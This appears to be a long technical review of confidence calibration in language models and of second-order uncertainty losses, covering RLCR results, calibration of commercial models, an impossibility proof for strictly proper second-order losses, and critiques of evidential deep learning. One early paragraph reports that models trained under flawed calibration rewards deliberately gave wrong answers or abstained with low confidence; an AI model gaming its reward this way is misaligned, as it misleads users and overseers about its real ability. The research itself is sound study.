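In Damani and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model for this analysis reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Stopping the RLCR model from doing the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its replies. In the mathematics experiment, a short warm-up on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration further, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%.

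The token probability of the correctness-only model's answers had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, almost as bad as that of the model's stated confidence. But token probability was better at ranking answers. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR's stated confidence and 50% for the correctness-only model's stated confidence. Someone with labelled data could recalibrate those token probabilities and get a useful forecast on similar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the figures were 60% for token probability and 68% for RLCR, so training the stated confidence helped more there.

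A separate network trained to predict whether the model trained only for correctness was right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. However, this method requires a second large model, and its Brier score on unfamiliar questions was worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

Sampling the RLCR model repeatedly on the same question revealed inconsistent confidences that scoring one reply at a time would miss. Only one of several contradictory answers can be right, so their confidences should add up to no more than 100%. The model's totals stayed close to that limit on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions. Even so, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence produced more accurate final answers than a plain majority vote.

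Damani et al. worried that larger models would exploit a badly designed reward, but did not clearly demonstrate it. Tan and colleagues demonstrated it in experiments on HotpotQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Under rewards that fail their test, models selectively gave wrong answers or abstained with low confidence, while rewards that pass it were resistant to this problem. Models also tended to end up less confident when the reward penalized overstatement more heavily than when it penalized understatement more heavily.

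Later work changes what the stated confidence describes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples several responses to each question and uses the share that are right to set targets for stated confidence. Computing this success rate requires the correct answer, unlike measuring agreement among responses. The rate measures how hard the question is for the model, so used alone it would set the same target for right and wrong responses to that question. The paper therefore adjusts the target for each response to help separate right from wrong, and proves that this doesn't change the best confidence for the question as a whole. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and also bases its reward on the Brier score.

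### Stated confidence in commercial models

Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the much larger systems that most people use. Wang and colleagues measured stated confidence in ten models released in 2025, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The figures below are averages over penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns give the score per question, adjusted for the size of the penalty. In the first of these, the model decided for itself whether to answer. In the second, Wang et al. decided by applying the best rule to the model's stated confidence.

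| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | 0.52 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 0.33 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | 0.42 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
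| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 0.82 | 0.78 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang et al. conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. The failure to act is well supported. A penalty of 10 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence, yet GPT-5-mini, whose stated confidence averaged 67%, answered nearly everything. It is doubtful, though, that the models knew how uncertain they were on these questions. All ten had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Answering only when the stated confidence exceeded the threshold improved every model's score, but every score remained below zero, the score for never answering.

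These numbers depend heavily on the exam. Models get most of its questions wrong, so even moderate confidence is usually overconfidence, while claiming 90% confidence on easy arithmetic would produce little calibration error. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and a calibration error measured on one generation is poor evidence about the next.

A low calibration error on such an exam wouldn't prove that a model is safe to rely on either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. Its users would receive only false answers, and some would ignore the 0% confidence. Any figure for stated confidence therefore needs to be reported with the model's accuracy and abstention rate.

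## Can a loss on single outcomes reward an honest second-order forecast?

A second-order forecast Q has a spread as well as a mean, and training will favour an honest spread only if the loss rewards one. No loss can do this if each input comes with a single outcome. Before the short proof, it helps to settle what an honest spread would match, because researchers have at least three different things in mind.

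### Three targets for the spread

In the earlier example of the town, it rains on 50% of mornings when the barometer is low and 10% of mornings when it is high, and the two kinds of morning are equally common. A visitor without a barometer has recorded ten mornings, three of them rainy. How wide should the visitor's Q be?

One answer is that Q should match the visitor's own belief. Starting from a flat prior over the town's overall frequency of rain, the visitor's updated belief, called the posterior, should be Beta(4,8), which has mean 0.333 and standard deviation 0.131. Nobody else can observe the posterior, and it depends on the prior.

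Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a target that needs no prior. If many visitors each recorded ten fresh mornings and used the share that were rainy as their forecast, their forecasts would vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 0.145. For a neural network, the equivalent is to draw a new training set of the same size, train the network again, note its forecast for the input in question, and repeat. The distribution of those forecasts is the reference distribution. Jürgens and colleagues approximated it with 100 fresh training sets in a simulation, where they controlled the process that generated the data.

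The reference distribution describes a method of forecasting, not the evidence that one forecaster has. A visitor whose ten mornings were all dry has the same reference distribution as one who saw three wet mornings out of ten, although their beliefs should differ a good deal. The reference distribution also changes with the network's design, the training loss and the optimiser, so Jürgens et al. don't think it should necessarily count as the true epistemic uncertainty.

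The reference distribution also misses bias. A visitor who ignores the records and always says 50% would give the same forecast after any ten mornings, so the reference distribution has no spread, even though every forecast is 20 points too high. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that second-order methods in general overlook bias, and therefore overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They argue that these methods also capture only some of the sources of variance.

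*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) bases its target on how the true probability varies among inputs. The visitor treats low- and high-barometer mornings alike, so the target for any morning is an even split between 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The paper calls this split the Bayes mixture. Given a way of grouping inputs, a model is higher-order calibrated if its Q matches the mixture of true probabilities within each group.

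| Target for the visitor's Q | Mean, 10 mornings | Standard deviation, 10 mornings | Standard deviation, 1,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, from a flat prior | 0.333 | 0.131 | 0.014 |
| Reference distribution | 0.300 | 0.145 | 0.014 |
| Mixture of true probabilities | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

(The last column supposes that 300 of the 1,000 mornings were rainy.) More records narrow the belief and the reference distribution because both concern one fixed number, the town's overall frequency of rain. The mixture concerns a probability that varies from morning to morning, so only a barometer would narrow it. Bengs and colleagues (2022) required the spread to shrink as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit, and the mixture fails that requirement by design.

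If an honest report is the one the forecaster's information supports, the belief is the natural target. The other two have the advantage of being measurable, at least in a simulation or with enough extra data.

### The score of a second-order forecast

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the definition of properness to second-order forecasts. Let R be the second-order forecast that someone reports, and let ℓ(R, y) be its loss when the outcome is y. If the forecaster believes Q, the expected loss of reporting R is

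S(R, Q) = average over θ drawn from Q of [θ × ℓ(R, 1) + (1 − θ) × ℓ(R, 0)].

The bracket is the ordinary expected loss for a coin with a known bias θ. We average it over Q because the forecaster doesn't know the bias. The loss is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(R, Q) for every belief Q and every report R, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when R = Q. Only strict properness would give forecasters a reason to report their spread honestly.

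### The proof

1. Fix a report R. Its losses ℓ(R, 1) and ℓ(R, 0) are just two numbers, so the bracket is a straight line in θ.
2. The average of a straight line over Q is the height of the line at the mean of Q. Writing m for that mean, S(R, Q) = m × ℓ(R, 1) + (1 − m) × ℓ(R, 0). Nothing else about Q affects the expected loss.
3. Take two different second-order forecasts, Q and Q′, with the same mean. By step 2, S(R, Q) = S(R, Q′) for every report R.
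4. Strict properness requires Q to beat Q′ for someone who believes Q, so S(Q, Q) < S(Q′, Q). It also requires Q′ to beat Q for someone who believes Q′, so S(Q′, Q′) < S(Q, Q′).
5. By step 3, S(Q′, Q) equals S(Q′, Q′), and S(Q, Q′) equals S(Q, Q). The two requirements therefore become S(Q, Q) < S(Q′, Q′) and S(Q′, Q′) < S(Q, Q), which contradict each other.

The argument holds whatever the formula for ℓ, even if ℓ is discontinuous. It also holds with more than two classes or with numerical outcomes, where the mean forecast is a distribution instead of the single number m.

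Suppose a drawer holds bent coins, half of which land heads 10% of the time and half 90% of the time. One forecaster has picked a coin from the drawer without knowing which kind it is, and so considers 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely to be its probability of heads. Another has a coin known to be fair, and is certain that the probability is 0.5. Both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. If a report's loss is a on heads and b on tails, both forecasters expect a loss of (a + b)/2. They therefore rank all reports in the same order, even though their honest reports differ.

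The table shows three attempts to separate them. The first loss is the Brier score of the mean forecast, and the other two add or subtract the variance of the reported Q, which is 0.16 for the even split.

| Loss | Expected loss of reporting "certain of 0.5" | Expected loss of reporting the even split | Report that both forecasters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | neither |
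| Brier score of the mean, plus variance | 0.25 | 0.41 | certain of 0.5 |
| Brier score of the mean, minus variance | 0.25 | 0.09 | the even split |

Penalizing variance makes the forecaster with the bent coin claim more certainty than the evidence supports. If the loss rewards variance instead, the forecaster with the fair coin has to pretend to be ignorant. Both would then do better still by reporting an even split between 0 and 1, which brings the expected loss to 0. Changing the size of the bonus or penalty doesn't help, because both forecasters respond in the same way.

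Ordinary proper losses avoid this problem because each first-order belief implies a different outcome distribution. Two forecasters who believe different probabilities of rain, for example, expect rain at different rates, so a loss can make reporting their own belief the best choice for each of them. Many second-order beliefs, however, share the same outcome distribution.

### Bigger test sets and the size of the gap

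A single case can't reveal the spread, and neither can a large test set if the forecaster's beliefs about different inputs are independent. The probability of any pattern of outcomes is then a product of probabilities that depend only on the means, so even a loss computed on the whole test set at once couldn't detect the spread. For example, someone without a barometer couldn't distinguish a million mornings in the town from a million mornings that each had a 30% chance of rain.

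Every step of the proof still holds if the true mixture replaces the believed Q, because each morning's θ is in effect a draw from the mixture and the weather is then a draw from θ.

A loss on single outcomes also cannot teach a model to report the reference distribution, for a slightly different reason. The outcome for an input depends on that input's true θ, not on how much a network's forecast would vary between training sets. With unlimited data, the Q that minimises the average loss is the same whether the reference distribution describes training sets of a hundred examples or a million.

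The proof doesn't cover several outcomes from the same θ. Two heads in a row have a probability of 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.41 for the coin from the drawer, so a second toss gives information about the spread. Outcomes for different inputs can give similar information if one unknown fact affects all their probabilities.

A score on a single outcome can leave out much of a forecaster's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty by the average excess loss from using the mean forecast when the true probability is θ, with θ drawn from Q. For any strictly proper first-order loss, this measure is zero only when Q is a single point, and it never falls when Q becomes more dispersed around the same mean. Under the Brier score it is the variance of Q, which is 0 for the fair coin and 0.16 for the bent coin from the drawer. Under log loss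 it is 0 and 0.37, out of a total expected loss of 0.69. Learning which kind of bent coin it was would therefore remove more than half of the expected log loss, yet a report that completely hides this uncertainty gets the same score on a single toss as an honest one.

### Proper losses that ignore the spread

The proof rules out strictly proper losses but not proper ones. Applying any proper first-order loss to the mean forecast of Q gives a proper loss. Under log loss of the mean, for example, the honest Q achieves the lowest expected loss, but so does every other Q with the same mean. The loss doesn't depend on the spread of Q around its mean, just as the Brier score could not separate Beta(8,4) from Beta(800,400).

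Every proper loss on single outcomes has this indifference. If a loss is proper and Q and Q′ share a mean, then

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(Q′, Q) = S(Q′, Q′) ≤ S(Q, Q′) = S(Q, Q).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Two reports with the same mean must then have the same expected loss for anyone whose belief has that mean. If the entropy of the loss is a smooth curve, the two reports also have the same loss on each outcome, because a smooth curve has only one tangent at each point. At a kink, their losses on an outcome may differ. For example, under right-or-wrong accuracy, a designer could give the report "certain of 0.5" a loss of 1/2 on either outcome and score the even split as a bet on heads. Both would still have an expected loss of 1/2.

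To check a proposed second-order loss on single outcomes, one can calculate m × ℓ(R, 1) + (1 − m) × ℓ(R, 0) for two second-order forecasts R with the same mean m. If the results differ, the loss is improper, because it can reward a forecaster for misreporting the spread. If they agree for every such pair, the loss may be proper, but it gives no reason to report one spread instead of another.

A designer can make a loss on single outcomes strictly proper by restricting the permitted reports. For example, if every Q had to be a Beta distribution with a + b = 10, the mean would determine the spread, and log loss of the mean would be strictly proper within that family. But the designer would then have fixed the amount of evidence in advance, and the forecaster could not report any other amount.

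Jürgens and colleagues examined whether the mean forecast determines Q in three standard families. It doesn't for Dirichlet distributions over classes, or for the normal-inverse-gamma distributions that researchers use for numerical outcomes. In the normal-inverse-gamma family, a forecast with a total variance of 2 may have 1 unit of aleatoric and 1 unit of epistemic variance, or 1.5 units of aleatoric and 0.5 units of epistemic variance, with the same mean forecast.

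For counts, however, the mean forecast can reveal the spread of Q. Suppose the number of emergency calls in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, and a forecaster expresses doubt about the hourly rate with a gamma distribution Q. If the rate has mean 4 and variance 4, the number of calls has mean 4 and variance 8. The extra variance equals the variance of Q, so each Q gives a different mean forecast, as Jürgens and colleagues find.

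The result here depends entirely on the Poisson assumption. If one accident often prompts several people to call, the count may have a variance of 8 even for someone who knows everything relevant about that hour. Training would still produce a wide Q over rates, and more data would never narrow it. Jürgens et al. therefore call the epistemic uncertainty arbitrary in this case too. The proof also holds if a forecaster can be certain of the wider count distribution, because that belief has the same mean forecast as the gamma.

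### The theorems of 2023 and a check on them

Bengs and colleagues reach a similar negative conclusion through a longer argument, but some of their intermediate theorems are false as stated.

Theorem 4.4 extends the tangent description of proper losses. A second-order loss is proper if and only if its expected losses are tangents to some concave function G of the whole second-order forecast. The theorem's strict version, which requires G to be strictly concave, is also true, but no loss meets that requirement. A tangent here has one number for each outcome, so its height at Q depends only on the mean of Q. G must therefore have the same value for all second-order forecasts with the same mean. This makes G constant on the line between any two such forecasts, so it can't be strictly concave.

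That observation would have been enough to rule out strictly proper losses. Bengs et al. instead set out to show that large families of losses aren't even proper. Theorem 5.1 covers outcomes that are classes, and Theorem 5.2 covers outcomes that are numbers. Each theorem has two parts.

According to Theorem 5.1(i), no loss is proper if it meets two conditions. First, for each outcome, one report has a lower loss than another exactly when its mean forecast gives that outcome a higher probability. Second, the loss is "almost continuous" in the report.

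The two-class Brier score of the mean is a counterexample. A report with mean r has a loss of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Both losses are continuous, and the first falls as r rises while the second falls as r drops. A forecaster whose belief has mean m expects a loss of m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r², which is lowest at r = m. The loss therefore meets the theorem's conditions and is proper. Log loss of the mean is a counterexample for any number of classes if infinite losses are allowed.

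The proof compares an honest report Q, whose mean m is small but positive, with a report R that is certain the event won't happen. It asks for m to be smaller than

1 / (1 + [ℓ(R, 1) − ℓ(Q, 1)] / [ℓ(Q, 0) − ℓ(R, 0)]),

in which case R would beat honesty. Bengs et al. take continuity to guarantee that such a Q exists. But the bound itself depends on Q, and it shrinks as m does. For the Brier score of the mean, the two differences are 2m − m² and m², so the bound is m/2, and no positive m is smaller than half of itself. With m = 0.1, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.09 and the certain one has 0.10.

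Theorem 5.1(ii) covers losses under which, for some outcome y, a report Q̄ has a lower loss than Q even though the mean of Q̄ gives y a lower probability than the mean of Q does. It also requires that the loss under each other outcome minus the loss under y, summed over the other outcomes, be no larger for Q̄ than for Q. With two classes, the theorem is correct but not very informative, because its conditions imply that Q̄ has a lower loss than Q whichever outcome occurs. Nobody would report Q under such a loss, whatever they believed.

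It fails with three classes. Suppose the loss is the Brier score of the mean, summed over the classes as in Brier's original version, and y is class 1.

| Mean forecast | Loss if class 1 | Loss if class 2 | Loss if class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.52 |
| Q̄: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Q̄ has the lower loss under class 1 despite giving that class a lower probability. The differences for Q̄ add up to 0, and those for Q add up to −0.40 + 0.80 = 0.40, so all the conditions hold. Yet the loss is proper. Someone who believes Q expects a loss of 0.48 from reporting Q and 0.67 from reporting Q̄. The proof requires differences weighted by the probability of each class, but the condition adds them up unweighted, so class 3, which Q rules out, counts as much as class 2.

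Theorem 5.2(i) is the numerical counterpart of 5.1(i), and it fails in the same way. According to the theorem, a continuous loss cannot be proper if it is always lower for the report whose mean is closer to the observed value. Squared error of the mean meets this condition, yet it is proper for beliefs with finite variance, because the expected squared error is lowest at the believed mean. The proof has the same faulty step as that of 5.1(i), including the bound of one half. It mixes two distributions with weights 1 − λ and λ, and for squared error it needs λ to be smaller than λ/2, which is impossible for a positive weight.

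Theorem 5.2(ii) is correct. It assumes that a forecaster is certain of some distribution, and that another report has a lower loss for observations near its mean and a lower average loss for observations further away. The other report then has a lower expected loss, so the loss is improper. These assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion, but they still provide a usable test, which Bengs et al. apply to one published loss for numerical outcomes.

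The preprint that Bengs and colleagues released in January 2023 and the version published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning both contain the two faulty parts of Theorem 5.1 and the faulty part of Theorem 5.2. The published version explains the reduction to two classes at more length and adds that the results don't "completely exclude" the existence of a suitable loss, but it doesn't change the conditions. As of January 2026, the paper's page in the conference proceedings showed no correction.

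### What the errors change

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, there seems to be no loss that rewards honest second-order forecasts as proper losses reward honest first-order ones. That claim still holds, and the "seems" is unnecessary when each input has one outcome and the family of reports is unrestricted. The five-step proof doesn't rely on any of the faulty theorems.

The stronger claim that losses of the mean are improper does not hold. Any loss that meets the condition of 5.1(i) gives equal losses to reports with equal means, so it can't favour a peaked Q over a flat one with the same mean. Bengs et al. nevertheless comment that such losses make a learner tend towards peaked second-order forecasts, and they present them as a generalisation of published losses with too little regularisation, the added term that discourages a narrow Q. Those published losses average a first-order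 loss over Q, which with the Brier score adds the variance of Q to the Brier score of the mean. They therefore don't meet the condition, and the quick check shows that they are improper for a simpler reason. An engineer who only needs good mean forecasts can safely use log loss of the mean, as long as nobody interprets the spread of Q.

Hüllermeier (2024) overstates the result more plainly in the slides for a later talk, *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The slides state, without conditions, that no second-order loss is proper. But they define properness with "≤", so a loss that is always zero is proper and refutes the claim. The claim would be true if it said "strictly proper".

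### Does an honest spread need a prior?

Bengs and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from scoring a second-order forecast against an outcome. An outcome tests a forecast of outcomes, so the natural test of a forecast of probabilities would be a revealed probability. Murphy and von Holstein studied losses based on revealed probabilities in 1971.

Suppose someone later announced each coin's true bias, and the forecasters were scored with the CRPS, a loss for forecasts of a quantity. The forecaster with the bent coin would expect a loss of 0.2 from reporting the even split and 0.4 from claiming to be certain that the bias is 0.5. The forecaster with the fair coin would expect 0.2 from the even split and 0 from honestly reporting certainty that the bias is 0.5. Each would do best by being honest. If the toss itself, coded 0 or 1, replaces the bias in the formula, both expect 0.3 from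 the even split and 0.5 from certainty, so the forecaster with the fair coin does better by misreporting. Bengs et al. credit Whitcomb and Benson with pointing out a similar problem with the CRPS in 1996.

Standard training data doesn't include the true probability for each input, and since that probability is fixed, there is no distribution of it to sample. Bengs et al. conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty is "necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior", so it can't be frequentist, meaning based on observed frequencies alone. The prior will influence how much uncertainty the learner reports.

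This is right for the belief target. Two honest visitors with different priors may report different spreads after the same ten mornings, and no loss on outcomes can be used to choose between them.

The claim goes too far if it covers every kind of honest spread. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves wrote a 2024 paper with Jürgens that defines the reference distribution in explicitly frequentist terms. One can approximate that distribution without a prior by retraining a network on resampled data, although the approximation can be poor. For example, resampling ten dry mornings always gives ten dry mornings, and therefore no spread. The mixture of true probabilities doesn't need a prior either, if several outcomes are available for each input. In each case the information about the spread comes from a prior, repeated training or extra labels, rather than from a loss on single outcomes.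 In his slides, Hüllermeier accepts that prior knowledge has an influence and that epistemic uncertainty has no true value, but he leaves open whether one could represent it more objectively.

Jessica (2024), in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, remarks that the result may seem obvious to Bayesians, because no true second-order distribution exists to score a forecast against. She still thinks it is useful, since machine learning researchers have proposed many losses meant to reward honest second-order forecasts. She also resists the conclusion that the spread doesn't matter because loss minimisation has no place for it. In her view, stating the spread helps people communicate what they believe and find out what went wrong when a model fails.

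A loss on single outcomes can't reward an honest second-order forecast because the probability of one outcome depends only on the mean of the second-order distribution. The lack of a true second-order distribution is probably not the real obstacle. A proper first-order loss rewards honesty about a one-off event, such as an election, even if the event has no true probability beyond what people believe about it. And the mixture of true probabilities among similar mornings does exist, yet a loss on single outcomes still can't reward a forecaster for reporting it.

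One of the researchers behind higher-order calibration replied to Jessica's post that true probabilities are sometimes available. For example, several people can label the same image independently, or a small model can learn from a larger model's probabilities (distillation). In both cases the learner gets more than a single outcome for each input, so the impossibility proof does not apply.

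## What second-order losses in use teach a model to report

No loss on single outcomes can reward an honest spread, yet since 2018 researchers have trained many networks on such losses and used the reported spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. What determines that spread instead depends on the loss. Averaging an ordinary loss over Q drives the spread towards zero. Adding a penalty holds the spread at a level the engineer sets, often without realising it. In deep evidential regression, a popular method for forecasting quantities, the spread depends largely on how quickly the network learned.

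### From logits to evidence

A classifier normally exponentiates its logits and divides each result by their sum. Evidential deep learning keeps the undivided numbers and uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, or of a Beta distribution if there are two classes. Outputs of 8 and 4 give Beta(8,4), while 800 and 400 give Beta(800,400). An ordinary classifier would report 66.7% in both cases, because the division discards the sum. Evidential methods try to make the sum measure the amount of evidence behind the forecast.

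Evidential networks are attractive because they need less computation. An ensemble needs several trained networks, and Bayesian methods usually need many samples for each forecast, but an evidential network produces Q in one pass. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) notes with some concern that engineers have already used the regression version in medicine and other safety-critical fields.

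Jürgens and colleagues list 16 evidential methods. Ten of them, mostly classifiers, calculate a first-order loss for each θ and then average the losses over Q. The other six, mostly for numerical outcomes, average the forecasts over Q and then calculate the loss of the mean forecast. The order matters because only the averaged loss depends on the spread.

### Averaging a loss over Q rewards false certainty

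Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) average the Brier score over Q, and Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) average log loss. Both methods also add a penalty, whose effect is easier to see after looking at the averaged loss alone.

Let m be the mean of Q. For any θ, the error θ − y is the sum of θ − m and m − y. Squaring this sum and averaging over Q removes the cross term, because θ − m averages zero. That leaves

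average of (θ − y)² over Q = (m − y)² + variance of Q.

The averaged Brier score is therefore the Brier score of the mean plus the variance of Q, so any spread in Q raises the loss, whatever the outcome. If the squared errors are summed over both classes, each of these terms doubles. The table shows the expected losses for a fair coin.

| Report | Variance of Q | Averaged Brier score | Averaged log loss |
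|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.083 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
| Beta(20,20) | 0.006 | 0.256 | 0.706 |
| Beta(200,200) | 0.0006 | 0.2506 | 0.694 |
| Certain of 0.5 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

The newcomer who has never seen the coin would honestly report Beta(1,1), which has the highest loss in the table. Log loss behaves like the Brier score because both are convex in the forecast, so the average loss over several forecasts is never lower than the loss of the average forecast.

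In 2022, Bengs and colleagues compared this loss to scoring a forecaster who must submit one θ drawn at random from Q. Such a forecaster would rather submit the mean every time. The same thing happens one level down. Suppose a forecaster says 70%, and the examiner draws a "rain" or "dry" prediction at random with those odds and marks it right or wrong. The expected loss is then 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, which is absolute error, the improper loss that rewards exaggeration.

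On actual data, the averaged loss is lowest when Q is a spike at the observed frequency. The spike is at 0.7 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and also after 7,000 heads in 10,000. After a single toss that lands heads, the loss is lowest for a forecaster who is certain that the coin always lands heads. Bengs and colleagues prove this for all convex first-order losses, so the learner's uncertainty can't decrease with more data because it is zero from the start. Concave losses, which engineers sometimes use to limit the influence of outliers, are even worse because they favour a spike at 0 or 1 even if the data contain both heads and tails.

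Jürgens and colleagues extended the result to networks flexible enough to give each input its own Q. They tested it in a simulation in which the probability of a positive outcome rose from 50% to 90% and fell back to 50% as a single input went from 0 to 0.5. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Under the averaged log loss, the networks' 95% intervals were extremely narrow, but networks trained on fresh data sets disagreed visibly.

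In a longer experiment, 40 networks were trained on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 passes through the data, and the Beta parameters were still growing at the end. The fair-coin table suggests why the growth takes so long. Going from Beta(2,2) to Beta(20,20) lowers the averaged Brier score by 0.044, but going on to Beta(200,200) lowers it by less than 0.006. A network trained this way may therefore still report some spread, but the size of that spread depends partly on when the engineer stopped training.

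### A penalty sets the amount of evidence in advance

To stop Q from collapsing, most methods add a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the uniform distribution, where λ is a positive number the engineer chooses. This is the same as rewarding the entropy of Q.

Suppose the true probability of the event is p. Write Q(θ) for the density of Q, so that its divergence from the uniform distribution is the average of ln Q(θ) over Q. The expected loss under the averaged log loss is then

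average over Q of [−p ln θ − (1 − p) ln(1 − θ) + λ ln Q(θ)].

Taking λ outside and combining the logarithms gives

λ × average over Q of ln { Q(θ) / [θ^(p/λ) × (1 − θ)^((1−p)/λ)] }.

The denominator is the density of a Beta distribution, apart from a constant. The whole expression is therefore λ times the divergence of Q from that Beta distribution, plus a constant. It is lowest when the two are equal:

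Q = Beta(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1 − p)/λ).

The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so with p = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, the best report is Beta(8,4) whether there were 10 examples or 10,000. Starting from a uniform prior, 7 heads in 10 tosses would give the same distribution. In effect, λ sets the reported uncertainty to the level that 1/λ observed outcomes would justify.

| λ | Best report when p = 0.7 | Mean | Standard deviation | Aleatoric uncertainty (average entropy) |
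|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.567 | 0.248 | 0.79 bits |
| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.86 bits |
| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.001 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.88 bits |

The penalty also distorts the other two quantities in the table. The mean stays below 0.7 even with unlimited data, so a large λ damages the first-order forecast. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changes with λ, although it should depend only on p and equal 0.88 bits here.

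With a finite sample, the observed frequency takes the place of p. At λ = 0.1, a learner who has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses happens to report the honest distribution, Beta(8,4). After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the learner still reports Beta(8,4), whose standard deviation is now nearly 30 times too large. After one toss that lands heads, the learner reports Beta(11,1), which would be honest after ten heads in a row. The honest report after one head, Beta(2,1), has a standard deviation three times as large. So this learner becomes less certain as it sees more data.

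The penalty comes from Bayesian statistics. Bissiri and colleagues showed in 2016 that the posterior minimises the total loss on all the data plus a single divergence from the prior. For a coin and log loss, this gives the usual Beta(1 + heads, 1 + tails). Evidential methods instead add the divergence to the loss of every training example, so the prior's weight grows as fast as the data's, and more data never outweighs it.

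Setting λ = 1/N, where N is the number of tosses, would correct this for a coin. Bengs and colleagues consider a λ that falls as N grows, but object that the learner's uncertainty would still be controlled from outside. With a million training photographs, λ = 1/N would also make the model report the certainty that a million observed outcomes per photograph would justify, when each photograph usually has one.

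A sufficiently flexible network trained with the penalty has a + b = 2 + 1/λ for every input that the training data cover. So common and rare kinds of input get the same amount of evidence, and the mean alone determines the spread. A dermatologist therefore can't use the ideal solution to find out which of two familiar-looking moles has less evidence behind its forecast.

The best report also depends on the first-order loss. For the averaged Brier score, the same derivation gives a bell curve centred on p with variance λ/2, cut off at 0 and 1. At p = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 0.19, compared with 0.131 under log loss. Bengs and colleagues object that the learner's knowledge of the coin shouldn't depend on which loss the engineer uses. They also plot the penalised loss for a learner who knows that a coin is fair. By the formula, this learner does best to report Beta(3,3)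 if λ is 1/4 and the nearly flat Beta(1.5,1.5) if λ is 1. So Q can be wide just because the reward for being more precise was too small.

### Does the 2022 simulation agree?

Bengs and colleagues support their argument with a simulation whose results are easy to misread. They simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses of a coin, then searched among mixtures of two Beta distributions for the Q with the lowest penalised loss, using the averaged Brier score. They repeated this ten times for each setting and reported the average entropy of Q. They calculated entropy over 1,000 bins between 0 and 1, so a flat Q has about 9.97 bits and a Q with all its probability in one bin has 0.

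If they had added the penalty to every example, as in their formula, the entropy would barely depend on N. The table compares the calculated value with the entropies they reported for a fair coin.

| λ | Calculated, penalty on every example, any N | Reported, N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 6.530 | 4.869 | 3.441 | 1.575 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.189 | 6.430 | 4.935 | 3.215 |
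| 10 | 10.0 | 9.678 | 8.190 | 6.530 | 4.870 |

The reported entropy falls steadily as N grows and appears to depend only on λ/N. For example, it is 6.530 bits both for λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and for λ = 10 with 10,000. A single penalty added to the summed loss would produce this pattern. The best Q would then be a bell curve with variance λ/(2N), whose entropy at λ/N = 0.001 matches the reported 6.530 bits.

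The simulation therefore probably applied the penalty once for the whole data set. That fits the results far better than a penalty on every example, but not perfectly. The results for ten tosses are noisy, and at λ = 0.00001 the reported entropy is zero throughout, whereas a single penalty should leave about 1.5 bits after ten tosses.

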